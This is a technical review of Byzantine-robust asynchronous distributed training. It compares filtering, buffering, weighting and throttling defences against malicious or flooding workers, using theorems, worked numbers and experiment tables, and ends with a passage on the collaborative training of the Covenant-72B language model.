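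If two honest workers again have the losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, and the trusted data resemble the first worker's, then a step along the second worker's gradient raises the trial loss anywhere between −1 and 1. Bant therefore leaves the second worker out. Zeno++ rejects the second worker's gradients until the model is within about 0.31 of 1, and AFLGuard with λ = 1.5 rejects them once x is above −0.33. All three methods take the model to about 1 without any attacker, as the copying attack did under a robust rule.

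Fang and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits by drawing more and more of the 100 trusted examples from a single digit. The table shows test errors, with 10% corresponding to a representative sample:

| Share of trusted data from one digit | Zeno++, no attack | AFLGuard, no attack | Zeno++, adapted attack | AFLGuard, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
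| 50% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% | 88% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% | 90% | 12% |

Zeno++ tolerated a moderate mismatch but failed at 80%, even without attackers. Fang and colleagues attribute this failure to honest gradients no longer having a positive cosine similarity with v.

AFLGuard probably held up better because λ was above 1. With λ = 1.5, it accepts a gradient perpendicular to v if the gradient is no more than about 1.1 times as long as v. This leniency lets shortened reversals through, but it also admits honest gradients that a skewed v would otherwise exclude. Fang and colleagues also chose λ using another 200 clean examples with the same distribution as the workers' data, so AFLGuard had some help from representative data even when its trusted data came from a single digit.

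Trusted data from an outside source can be good enough if they measure the same thing as the training data. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model to detect heart abnormalities on recordings from five hospitals, with 100 trusted recordings from a public dataset. For atrial fibrillation, Bant's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 without an attack and between 0.68 and 0.81 under four attacks. It was lowest under Fall of Empires, with only one honest hospital. AutoBant has the guarantee for non-convex losses but did worse in most of these tests, and its score fell to 0.28 when three of the five hospitals flipped their labels.

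Whether having trusted data is realistic depends on who owns the training data. Xie and colleagues point out that developers routinely set aside validation data, which would work as trusted data. Fang and colleagues give the example of Google, which could collect typing data from its employees to protect the training of a phone keyboard. They acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if someone poisons the trusted data.

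A representative sample is much harder to get when the data belong to many owners who will not share them. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) calls a dataset on the server a strong assumption and a problem for privacy. Xie and colleagues suggest that a group of trusted workers could upload data with added noise, but this requires knowing which workers to trust.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, also object that servers often cannot obtain trusted data that closely match the workers' data. Their method uses no such data and goes back to comparing workers. The server first discards updates that change too abruptly, as Kardam does. It then uses past updates to estimate what the absent workers would have sent, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the received and estimated updates.

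## Buffers and weights: comparing gradients that arrive at different times

SecureAFL compares workers by estimating the messages it has not received. Two other methods without trusted data compare only messages that workers have sent. In BASGD, from Yang and Li's *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, the server collects gradients until it has enough to compare. In Dahan and Levy's method, the server instead keeps the latest message from every worker, so it always has a full set to compare.

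### How the buffers work

BASGD divides the workers among B buffers on the server. With 15 workers and five buffers, each buffer serves three workers. Training then works as follows:

1. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the current model.
2. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the B averages and updates the model.
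3. The server empties all the buffers and starts again.

Workers never wait, but the model changes only once every buffer has received a gradient. Even if a Byzantine worker sends gradients very often, they go only into its own buffer.

Each buffer takes a plain average of its gradients, so one false gradient can spoil the average and waste the honest gradients in it. In the worst case, f Byzantine workers are in f different buffers, so Yang and Li recommend at least 2f + 1 buffers for the median. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, that means 11 buffers. Five buffers would be too few, because a random assignment would put attackers in at least three of them about 95% of the time.

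The next table shows the advantages and disadvantages of using more buffers. It assumes that all 25 workers report at random times, once a minute on average. The last column gives the lower bound on κ, 5/(B − 10), for a rule that must withstand five false inputs out of B.

| Buffers | Workers per buffer | Average time between updates | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.4 seconds | no protection |
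| 5 | 5 | 27 seconds | no protection |
| 11 | 2 or 3 | 84 seconds | 5 |
| 15 | 1 or 2 | 148 seconds | 1 |
| 20 | 1 or 2 | 200 seconds | 0.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 229 seconds | 0.33 |

With one buffer, BASGD is ordinary asynchronous training. With 25, the server waits for the slowest worker, as in a synchronous round. With 11, it receives about 35 gradients per update, whereas ordinary asynchronous training updates after every gradient. Five attackers, one in each of the five largest buffers, would also spoil the contributions of the eight honest workers who share those buffers.

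A silent worker can hold up training if no other worker uses its buffer. If no update happens within a set time, the server therefore empties the buffers and divides the recently responsive workers evenly among them. Five silent attackers would leave 20 workers, so with more than 20 buffers, some would never fill. Attackers could also respond before a reassignment and then fall silent, which would stall the next update if they had a buffer to themselves.

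### What the buffers guarantee

Yang and Li assume that the norm of a gradient never exceeds G. They also count an honest worker as faulty whenever its staleness exceeds a fixed limit. With 11 buffers and five Byzantine workers, no honest worker may exceed that limit. Tolerating three honest workers that exceed it, in addition to the five Byzantine ones, would take 17 buffers.

Their most general theorem covers any rule that keeps each coordinate within the range of the honest values. The squared gradient norm approaches an error floor at a rate of 1/√T. However, the parts of the floor due to noise and unequal data grow in proportion to the number of parameters, d, and the part due to staleness grows like d^(3/2). For a model with a million parameters, the floor exceeds G² unless the noise is less than about a millionth of G, so the bound is uninformative in practice.

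A second, more useful theorem shows that if a rule already works in synchronous training, BASGD with that rule has essentially the same error floor. Staleness appears only in terms that vanish as T grows, because the step size shrinks like 1/√T and so an old version of the model is never far from the current one.

The floor still contains the noise from random batches. In BASGDm, workers send their momentum instead of their latest gradients, and the server works as before. Yang and Li proved that this removes the floor if all workers draw on the same data and 1 − β shrinks in proportion to the step size. The squared gradient norm then goes to zero at rate 1/√T, as in synchronous training with momentum.

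Staleness slows BASGDm more than it slows undefended asynchronous training. If the largest staleness is τ, the bound for BASGDm after T updates contains a term of order τ/√T, compared with τ/T for undefended training. For τ = 50 and T = 10,000, these are 0.5 and 0.005, ignoring constants. Yang and Li suspect that some slowdown is unavoidable because staleness gives attackers more opportunity, but they do not know whether their bound is tight.

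Momentum does not reduce the error from unequal data, and Yang and Li call this an open problem for asynchronous training. The limits are clearer for synchronous training, where Ruan, Wang and Liu proved matching upper and lower bounds on the error, with and without momentum, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026).

### Experiments with BASGD

Yang and Li trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, whose speeds they varied artificially. Without attackers, BASGD was slightly less accurate than ordinary asynchronous training, and the gap widened as the number of buffers grew. Making 160 passes through the data took 1,172 seconds with undefended training, 1,191 seconds with BASGDm using ten buffers and the trimmed mean, and about 1,290 seconds with the geometric median or centered clipping instead. Buffering therefore adds little time per pass, although the number of model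 updates per pass may differ.

The next experiments included three attackers with ten buffers, or six attackers with 15 buffers, and tested two attacks that are easy to detect. In the first, which had defeated Kardam, Byzantine workers multiplied their gradients by −10, and BASGD kept training well. In the second, they added random noise to their gradients, and BASGD did much better than Kardam. The noise had a standard deviation in each coordinate of 0.2 times the gradient's length, so in a model with 100,000 parameters it would be about 63 times as long as the gradient.

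The Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough attacks need the honest gradients of the current round, which do not exist in asynchronous training, so the attackers used each honest worker's last message instead. BASGDm was clearly the best method in three of the four tests. In the fourth, with three attackers using A Little Is Enough, all methods did about equally well because the attack was too weak.

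The formula that sets the strength of the A Little Is Enough attack explains why. For 30 workers, it gives a shift of 0.05 standard deviations with three attackers and 0.21 with six. But the robust rule compares 15 buffers, and six attackers can spoil six of them. For the buffers, the same formula allows a shift of 0.76 standard deviations of the honest buffer averages. A better-informed attacker could therefore probably have done more damage.

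Momentum also helped in a language modelling test. With three attackers and 15 buffers, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under the two subtler attacks, but with momentum (BASGDm), every aggregation rule beat Kardam.

The clearest evidence that buffering saves time comes from a test with three additional workers that took ten times as long as the others. With a time limit between 0.1 and 10 seconds, BASGDm reached higher accuracy than synchronous training with momentum and the trimmed mean did in the same time. With a limit of 0.01 seconds, the server emptied the buffers so often that it rarely updated the model, and with a limit of 100 seconds, it waited too long for the slow workers.

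### Weighting workers by their updates

Dahan and Levy's server stores each worker's latest message and the number sᵢ of messages that worker i has sent so far. Whenever a message arrives, the server replaces that worker's previous one, applies a robust rule to all n stored messages and updates the model. The server doesn't wait for the other workers, yet every update uses every worker's latest message.

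The rule weights each message by sᵢ, the number of messages worker i has sent. Suppose three workers report 1, 2 and 10 and have sent six, three and one messages, respectively. The ordinary median is 2, but the weighted median is 1 because the first worker has more than half of the total weight.

To define robustness for such rules, let λ be an upper limit on the Byzantine workers' share of the total weight, with λ below one half. A rule F is weighted robust with coefficient κ_λ if

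E‖F − x̄_H‖² ≤ κ_λ · (Σ sᵢρᵢ²)/(Σ sᵢ)

Both sums run over the honest workers. x̄_H is the weighted average of their messages, and ρᵢ² bounds the expected squared distance of worker i's message from that average. With equal weights, λ is f/n.

For the weighted versions of the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, Dahan and Levy proved

κ_λ = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))²

With equal weights and two attackers among ten workers, this is 1.8, about a quarter of the 7.1 that Allouah and colleagues proved for the unweighted rules.

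Even with no attackers, the coefficient is 1 instead of zero, so Dahan and Levy add a trimming step. The server computes the weighted median, selects the messages closest to it that together make up a share 1 − λ of the total weight, and averages them. The proved coefficient becomes 60λ(1 + κ_λ), which goes to zero as λ does. Because of the factor of 60, it is lower than the earlier coefficient only if Byzantine workers send less than about 0.8% of the updates.

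### Why the weights suit double momentum

The method reduces noise with μ²-SGD, an earlier algorithm by Levy that uses two kinds of averaging. The double momentum in Byz-DM21 instead applies the same running average twice.

The server computes a sequence of models w₁, w₂, … in the usual way, but sends workers the weighted average of all of them so far, with later ones given more weight. This average changes more slowly as training goes on. If the server keeps the model within a region of diameter D, the average moves by at most 4Dτ/t over the τ updates before update t. Messages of different ages therefore become more comparable.

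The workers average gradients. On its s-th message, worker i draws one random batch and computes its gradient at both the new and the previous model it received. It then updates its message dᵢ:

dᵢ_new = g_new + (1 − 1/s) · (dᵢ_old − g_old)

The difference between the two gradients adjusts the old average to the new model, much as in Byz-VR-MARINA. The factor 1 − 1/s makes the message an average over the worker's entire history, and its noise variance falls as 1/s.

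Weighting these averages by the number of messages behind them gives the combined average the lowest variance. Suppose one honest worker has sent 90 messages and another ten, so their averages have variances of 1/90 and 1/10. The unweighted mean of the two has a variance of 0.028. With weights of 90 and 10, the variance is 0.01, the same as for a single worker with 100 messages. These weights suit momentum with a fixed β less well, because its noise stops shrinking once the running average has settled.

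### The rate and why it is called optimal

For convex losses and workers that all draw on the same data, the expected gap to the lowest possible loss after T updates is at most of order

(G*D + LD²τ̄√(1 + κ_λ))/T + Dσ̃√(1 + κ_λn)/√T

Here G* is the length of the gradient at the best model in the region, and τ̄ is the largest staleness at each step, averaged over training. The noise σ̃² includes an extra term that grows when a worker's delays vary. The bound goes to zero as T grows and does not depend on d.

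Dahan and Levy call this rate optimal because it matches known rates in two cases. Without attackers, trimming makes κ_λ zero, and the bound matches the best possible rate for asynchronous training. When all workers take turns at equal speed, it matches the rate of Dahan and Levy's earlier synchronous method. If κ_λ is about λ, then with 25 workers and a Byzantine share of 20%, 1 + κ_λn = 6, so once the noise term dominates, training still needs about six times as many updates to reach the same error as it would without attackers.

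This requires the server to store n vectors of d numbers and run the robust rule on all of them after every message, whereas BASGD runs the rule only when the buffers are full. Each honest worker computes two gradients per message.

### Experiments with weights

The experiments used small image classifiers, which the theorem does not cover because their losses are not convex. The main test of weighting on CIFAR-10 had 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and some workers reported much more often than others. Byzantine workers sent a nominal 30% of the updates in a label flipping test and 40% in a sign flipping test. Weighted rules reached higher accuracy than unweighted ones in both tests.

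Weighting works better in this setting because the attackers were slower than average. An unweighted rule has to tolerate eight false messages out of 17, for which the formula gives a coefficient of 81. For a weighted rule with a Byzantine share of 30%, the formula gives 3.1. If five fast attackers among 25 workers sent 40% of the updates, the unweighted rule would do better, with a coefficient of 1.8 compared with 9 for the weighted rule.

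The attacks were probably also milder than stated. Otsuka and colleagues found that Dahan and Levy's code rounds the interval between Byzantine updates up to a whole number, so a setting of 40% makes every third update Byzantine, or about 33%. The same rounding turns a setting of 30% into 25%.

Another test compared noise reduction methods using nine workers, four of them Byzantine. Double momentum did only about as well as ordinary momentum, despite its better theoretical rate, and both generally beat training without momentum.

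Otsuka and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, with five Byzantine workers sending a third of the updates. Under the Fall of Empires attack, BASGDm with 11 buffers reached 96.0% accuracy, and Dahan and Levy's method with the weighted geometric median reached 94.0%.

They also measured how much speed the methods lose without attackers. Forty workers solved a least-squares problem, with plain averages in place of the robust rules. After 32,000 gradients, these were the remaining gaps to the lowest possible loss:

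| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary asynchronous training | 0.00014 |
| Synchronous training | 0.0035 |
| BASGDm | 0.0070 |
| BASGD | 0.0089 |
| Dahan and Levy's method | 0.018 |

All three defences made less progress per gradient than synchronous training, which shows that they lose most of what asynchronous training gains from updating the model after every gradient. They may not be slower in wall-clock time, because the comparison excludes the time that synchronous workers spend waiting.

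### When a minority of workers sends half of the updates

BASGD limits the number of Byzantine workers, while Dahan and Levy limit the fraction of updates that come from Byzantine workers. They argue this is the more natural measure because a fast worker influences asynchronous training more than a slow one. Their theorem requires the fraction to stay below one half throughout training. Read literally, this condition means the first two updates must both be honest, because one Byzantine update out of two is already half.

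Suppose again that five of 25 workers are Byzantine. If each reports r times as often as an honest worker, they send 5r updates for every 20 honest ones, a share of r/(4 + r):

| Reports per attacker for each report by an honest worker | Byzantine share of workers | Byzantine share of updates | Proved κ_λ for the weighted medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 4 |
| 3 | 20% | 43% | 16 |
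| 4 | 20% | 50% | none |

If the attackers report at four times the honest rate, the guarantee no longer applies. Slightly above that rate, they hold more than half of the total weight, and if they all send the same vector, the weighted median returns it. A single attacker among 25 workers would reach half of the weight by reporting 24 times as often as the others.

Such rates are easy to reach because a Byzantine worker does not have to compute anything. If an honest gradient takes a second and a made-up vector takes a hundredth of a second, one attacker can send about 80% of all updates. The assumption is more plausible for accidental faults, which are unlikely to make a machine send updates faster. Otsuka and colleagues object that the assumption excludes flooding, the main danger in asynchronous training.

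Removing the weights would stop attackers from gaining influence over the aggregate by sending more messages. But the server would still update the model after each false message, reusing the same stored honest messages as they grew staler. The theorem would also lose the noise reduction that depends on the weights.

### dSTAR: waiting for the fastest acceptable gradients

A server can also keep synchronous rounds but end them early. In *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024), the server waits only until it has accepted k gradients, then averages them. It discards later ones, so every gradient it uses was computed on the current model. This would be dangerous without a filter, because attackers can always respond first.

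Like Zeno++, the filter needs trusted data. In the first round, the server waits for all workers and takes the median of their gradients. It records the median's distance from the gradient on the trusted data and how well the two align. In later rounds, it accepts a gradient only if it does at least as well on both measures, so the threshold doesn't have to be set by hand. If fewer than k gradients pass, the server waits for all workers.

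In a simulation with 25 workers, 35% of them Byzantine and faster than the rest, k started at 8. A round took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 seconds when the server waited for all workers. On CIFAR-10, dSTAR reached 91–92% accuracy under both A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires. Each of the four synchronous rules compared fell to 47% or lower under at least one of the attacks, but the workers sent plain gradients, without the momentum that usually helps these rules.

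The proof of robustness requires an honest majority and a gradient that is large compared with its noise. With 16 honest workers and k = 8, the gradient must be at least twice as large as the typical noise. The guarantee therefore stops holding as training converges and the gradient shrinks, unless the workers use larger batches to reduce the noise.

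## Throttle: limiting workers that flood the server

In ordinary asynchronous training, every message moves the model, so attackers can gain influence by flooding the server with messages. Limiting the length of each message does not stop them, because a hundred messages of length 1 in the same direction outweigh one message of length 1 from each of 24 honest workers.

Flooding also makes honest gradients staler, because staleness is measured in server updates. If attackers send 94% of the updates, the model changes about 16 times as often between an honest worker's reports as it would without the attackers.

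Kardam rejects most repeated reports, BASGD confines them to the sender's buffer, and the guarantee of Dahan and Levy excludes floods that make up half of all updates. Throttle, the method of Otsuka and colleagues, accepts every report but gives a worker's repeated reports less and less weight. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All workers start from the same model.
2. When a worker reports for the first time in a round, the server passes the message through a robust rule and immediately updates the model, giving the message a weight of 1/n.
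3. The worker receives the new model and carries on. Its later messages in the same round have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is a number above 1. The server shortens any of these messages that are longer than a limit λ.
4. Once every worker has reported at least once, the round ends. The workers abandon any gradients in progress and restart from the current model, and the weights start again at 1/n.

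### How much weight one worker can gain

However often a worker reports, its total weight in a round stays below

1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1)

For 25 workers, this cap is about 10 at q = 1.1 and 0.08 at q = 26. The first reports of all 25 workers have a combined weight of 1, so at q = 1.1 a single flooding worker can have about ten times that weight.

How much harm this does depends on the length of the round, because fast honest workers can also report repeatedly. Suppose that 20 honest workers all take equally long to compute a gradient. The round ends as soon as each has reported once, with a combined weight of 0.8. Five flooding attackers can nearly reach their caps in that time:

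| q | Cap on one worker's weight | Five attackers' share of all weight in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2.04 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 49% |
| 26 | 0.08 | 33% |

To keep attackers below half of the weight in such a short round, q must exceed 1 + fn/(n − 2f), or about 9.3 here. In a very long round, most honest workers also approach their caps, and the attackers' share falls to about a fifth for any q.

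A large q gives up much of the speed of asynchronous training. While the server waits for the slowest worker, repeated reports from the other 24 workers can add at most 24/(q − 1) to the weight of the first reports. This limit is 240 at q = 1.1, 2.9 at q = 9.3 and 0.96 at q = 26. At q = 26, a round therefore has less than twice the total weight of a synchronous one, however long it lasts.

The weights fall from the first report onward only if q is at least n. With 25 workers and q = 1.1, a worker's first report has a weight of 0.04 and its second 0.91. Otsuka and colleagues set the first report's weight to 1/n so that the first reports together count as much as one synchronous update, and they found that this choice also made training more stable.

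The server counts reports per worker, so it has to know who sent each message. An attacker that could register under several identities would get a separate cap for each. Zeno++ avoids this problem because it tests each gradient regardless of who sent it.

### Robust aggregation one message at a time

The first reports in a round all start from the same model, so a robust rule could compare them, but they arrive at different times and the server applies each one immediately. A median won't work because it requires all n messages at once. Throttle needs a rule whose output is a sum of n parts, each of which the server can compute from one message and information it already has.

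Centered clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, has this form. The server starts from an anchor a and shortens each message's difference from it to at most a fixed radius:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [a + clip(xᵢ − a)]

Suppose again that nine honest workers send 1 and a tenth sends −59, which would pull a plain average to −5. With an anchor of 0.9 and a radius of 0.5, the honest messages are within the radius, so each is left unchanged and contributes 0.1. The server moves the false message to 0.4, so it contributes 0.04, and the total is 0.94. The order in which the messages arrive doesn't change this total. In Throttle, the anchor is the average of the previous round's clipped first reports, shortened if it is too long.

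Otsuka and colleagues prove that no such rule can work without outside information like the anchor. Suppose the server transforms each message x into A(x) and averages the results. If all workers send the same vector x, a robust rule must return x, so A(x) = x. This holds for every x, so the rule is a plain average, which a single attacker can control.

Centered clipping also needs a well-chosen anchor and radius. For their theorem, Otsuka and colleagues suggest a radius of 2G, where G is the maximum length of an honest gradient. Honest messages then always pass unchanged, but false ones can still be up to 2G from the anchor after clipping. Even if the anchor equals the honest average and there is no noise, five attackers among 25 workers can shift the result by 0.4G. Centered clipping with this radius therefore does not meet the theorem's assumption that the rule's error shrinks with the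 noise.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem measures training in effective steps, the total weight of all updates. A round in which every worker reports once is one effective step, and repeated reports add their weights. After R rounds and S effective steps, the bound on the squared gradient norm is of order

(R/S) · [κσ² + G²f²/(q − 1)²]

plus terms that vanish as S grows, the slowest at a rate of 1/√S. The κσ² term comes from the robust rule and is the usual error due to noise.

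The second term comes from false repeated messages. In the theorem, the server shortens repeated messages to length G, so replacing a false one with an honest gradient would change it by at most 2G. One attacker's repeated messages have a total weight of at most 1/(q − 1), so f attackers can shift the model by at most 2Gf/(q − 1) times the step size in one round. The error term is on the order of this shift squared.

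With five attackers, the term G²f²/(q − 1)² is 2,500G² at q = 1.1, 100G² at q = 1.5 and 0.04G² at q = 26. The first two values are uninformative because the theorem already assumes that squared gradients are at most G². The factor R/S reduces them when rounds are long, but with 25 workers it cannot bring them below about 10G² and 2G². The proof also multiplies the term by 34. In rounds without repeated honest reports, q would have to be nearly 300 to get this part of the bound below 0.01G².

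In return, the theorem requires no limit on the Byzantine share of updates or the staleness of honest gradients. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues proved in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (2022) that a guarantee for ordinary asynchronous training can depend on the number of workers instead of their delays. Because each worker has only one gradient in progress at a time, the model differs by at most n − 1 gradients from a hypothetical model that receives every gradient without delay. Under attack, most of the updates to that hypothetical model could be false. The proof for Throttle therefore compares the hypothetical model with a second one in which honest gradients replace the false updates, and the cap on weights keeps the two models close.

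Throttle lies between synchronous training with a robust rule and ordinary asynchronous training. As q becomes very large, only first reports count, and Throttle becomes the synchronous method, with an error floor of order κσ². As q approaches 1, repeated reports have nearly full weight, and Throttle becomes almost the same as the asynchronous method, apart from the restarts and the small weight of first reports. In this second limit, its convergence rate without attackers is similar to the one Mishchenko and colleagues proved, but the cap and the error term both grow without limit when there are attackers.

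The theorem requires every honest gradient, including its noise, to have a length of at most G. Shortening messages to length G therefore never changes an honest one. This bound excludes normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, and a loss such as x²/2 unless the model stays in a bounded region. All honest workers must also draw on the same data, so the theorem does not cover the effect of unequal data.

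### Experiments under flooding

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their main text describes 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, but the detailed settings list 20 workers, 15 of them honest. The attack experiments used q = 1.1 and q = 1.5, and the server shortened repeated messages to length 1. The theorem does not cover these runs because honest gradients were usually longer than 1. It also gives no useful bound at such a small q.

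In one flooding attack, every Byzantine message was the same random vector of length 10. In the other, each was a new random vector of that length. The honest workers' average speeds were proportional to 1, 2, …, 15, and the attackers ran at four different rates. With 15 honest workers, a round lasts about 150 honest updates on average, which allows a rough estimate of how much weight the attackers had:

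| Attacker's speed relative to the average honest worker | Byzantine share of updates | Byzantine share of weight, q = 1.1 | Byzantine share of weight, q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4.5 times | 60% | 41% | 31% |
| 15 times | 83% | 43% | 32% |
| 45 times | 94% | 43% | 32% |

Throttle thus kept the attackers below half of the weight even when they sent nearly all of the updates, and its accuracy stayed high. But these small values of q were enough only because the slowest honest workers made the rounds long. If all honest workers had been equally fast, as in the earlier example, the attackers could have held more than 90% of the weight.

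Dahan and Levy's weighted method with the geometric median did worse than Throttle under both kinds of flooding. Its guarantee no longer applied at the three higher rates because the attackers sent more than half of the updates.

BASGDm did worse than Throttle when the attackers repeated one fixed vector. Five attackers can corrupt five of BASGDm's 11 buffers, which is the most its aggregation rule can tolerate. Their identical false values can then push each coordinate to the edge of the honest range in the same direction every time, and momentum does not average this out.

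Kardam is hard to judge because its accuracy was low even without an attack. Throttle reached 99.2% without an attack, about as high as the best of the other methods. Throttle was also less sensitive to the step size than the weighted method. Its accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.2% over a hundredfold range of step sizes, while the weighted method's accuracy fell to about 11% at the largest step size.

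These experiments hardly tested the robust rule for first reports. The server used centered clipping with a radius of 100, which would normally leave a flooding vector of length 10 unchanged. At q = 1.1, first reports also made up less than 1% of the weight in a typical round. The protection came almost entirely from the weights and from shortening repeated messages.

Shortening messages may also have helped with staleness. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) proves that shortening removes the effect of the largest delay on the number of gradients that asynchronous training needs. A comparison with ordinary asynchronous training that shortened messages without reducing their weights would have separated the effect of shortening from the effect of reducing the weights.

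### Fall of Empires

Throttle also did well under most standard attacks when Byzantine workers sent a third of the updates. The exception was Fall of Empires, which Otsuka and colleagues call "Empire". Under that attack, Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy with its two settings, while BASGDm and the weighted method with the geometric median reached 94% or more.

Noise probably explains much of this gap. In this version of the attack, Byzantine workers send −6 times the average of the latest honest gradients. Most of the noise cancels in that average, so after the server shortens the false message to length 1, nearly all of it pushes the model the wrong way. An honest gradient shortened to length 1 is still noisy, so only part of it points in a useful direction.

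With two honest updates for every false one, the attack succeeds if the useful part of an honest message is shorter than 0.5. This happens when the noise is more than about 1.7 times as long as the true gradient, which is plausible for the batches of 16 images used here. Attackers that multiply their own gradients by −10 are less dangerous because their messages are as noisy as honest ones.

Throttle uses no momentum, unlike the two methods that withstood this attack. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum and tuning the length limit would narrow the gap. But momentum is a running average of gradients, so in asynchronous training it also accumulates stale ones. Momentum also would not remove the term G²f²/(q − 1)², which remains even when every honest worker computes a full gradient.

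The flooding attacks were crude by comparison. One used a random direction instead of one chosen to raise the loss, and another sent new random vectors that largely cancelled each other out. A stronger test would combine flooding with Fall of Empires, which already did serious damage when attackers sent only a third of the updates.

### Speed without attackers

Otsuka and colleagues also ran Throttle on the least-squares problem that they used to compare the speed of BASGD and the weighted method. The limit of 32,000 gradients included those that Throttle discarded at restarts. The researchers tuned the step sizes separately and turned off the length limit for Throttle. These were the remaining gaps to the lowest possible loss, averaged over the last tenth of training and three runs:

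| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 0.0035 |
| Ordinary asynchronous training | 0.00014 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 0.0000071 |
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 0.0000026 |

Throttle thus ended 19 to 54 times closer to the minimum than ordinary asynchronous training. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to its decreasing weights, which allow a larger step size. They rank q = 1.1 first in their main text, but q = 1.5 did better on average. The results for q = 1.1 varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain.

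In a second test, one worker slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient. Throttle made about as much progress per gradient as before, although training at q = 1.5 became less stable. The sleeping worker still sent 1.7% of the updates, compared with 2.5% for a worker at normal speed, so the delay was milder than it sounds. Both tests measured progress per gradient, so they do not show how much time Throttle saves.

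### A worker that never reports

A round ends only when every worker has reported, so a Byzantine worker can keep it from ending by staying silent. The other workers continue to report, but the weight of their reports keeps shrinking. At q = 1.5, a worker's 21st report in a round has a weight of 0.0003. Training then nearly stops, although the server still receives gradients and updates the model.

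If one of 25 workers goes silent, the other 24 can contribute a total weight of at most about 241 at q = 1.1, 49 at q = 1.5 and less than 2 at q = 26. A larger q protects better against flooding but makes a silent worker more harmful. An attacker can also control how often a new round starts by reporting only occasionally.

Otsuka and colleagues do not address this attack. Their algorithm has no time limit for a round, and their slow worker always reported eventually. The theorem still holds but does not help here, because its bound shrinks only as the number of effective steps grows, and a silent worker stops that growth.

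*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* uses a timer to reassign buffers when workers are unresponsive. A time limit in Throttle would likewise let a new round begin, but it could exclude slow honest workers and would need a new analysis. It would also shorten rounds, giving honest workers less time to build up weight, while a fast attacker could still reach its cap. The server would then need a larger q to limit flooding.

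## Language models trained by strangers over the internet

Most of the theorems described so far cover local steps, compression or stale updates separately, and most of the experiments used small image classifiers. The training of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, combined 30 local steps per round with heavy compression. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest collaborative run of its kind. The run used the SparseLoCo optimiser, the Gauntlet scoring scheme and Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token.

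The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of these updates entered the model. At least 70 different workers contributed over the run. Each worker was expected to have at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that such a model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

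### One round of training

No single server holds the model. A validator decides which updates count, and every worker then applies them to its own copy:

1. All workers start from the same model. Each takes 30 local steps on its assigned data with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size of each parameter using running averages of past gradients. This takes 20 minutes and covers about 11.8 million tokens per worker.
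2. The worker adds its displacement to 0.95 times the error it has stored from earlier rounds.
3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 coordinates, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. It stores the rest as the new error.
4. It uploads the message to cloud storage that all the other workers can read.
5. The validator scores the workers and publishes a list of at most 20 whose messages count.
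6. Every worker downloads those messages, scales them relative to their median length, averages them and updates its model.

Each value takes two bits and its position within the block another 12, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 32 bits per coordinate it would need 131,072, or 146 times as many. A message for the whole model is about two gigabytes instead of 288. Communication took 70 seconds per round on average, so workers spent about 94.5% of their time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that admitted only approved workers, communication took 8.3 minutes per round for a model about a seventh of the size.

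*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) tested SparseLoCo on smaller models with honest workers. With 512 million parameters, eight workers and 15 local steps per round, sending the 3% of coordinates chosen by Top-k gave a final loss of 2.70. Ordinary training reached 2.69, and DiLoCo, a standard method with local steps that sends every coordinate, reached 2.76. Choosing the coordinates at random raised SparseLoCo's loss to 2.98. The theorem for Byz-EF21 shows no such advantage for Top-k over random masks.

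Sarfi and colleagues suggest that Top-k works well here because the stored error acts like momentum. But two honest workers with identical displacements may send entirely different coordinates, as in the earlier examples of error feedback.

A coordinate-wise median would be a poor replacement for the average because each worker sends only one coordinate in 64, so the median would nearly always be zero. Byz-EF21 avoids this by keeping a full estimate for each worker, but for 20 workers and 72 billion parameters those estimates would take up 5.8 terabytes. Every worker would need a copy, since each does its own aggregation.

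### How Gauntlet chooses workers

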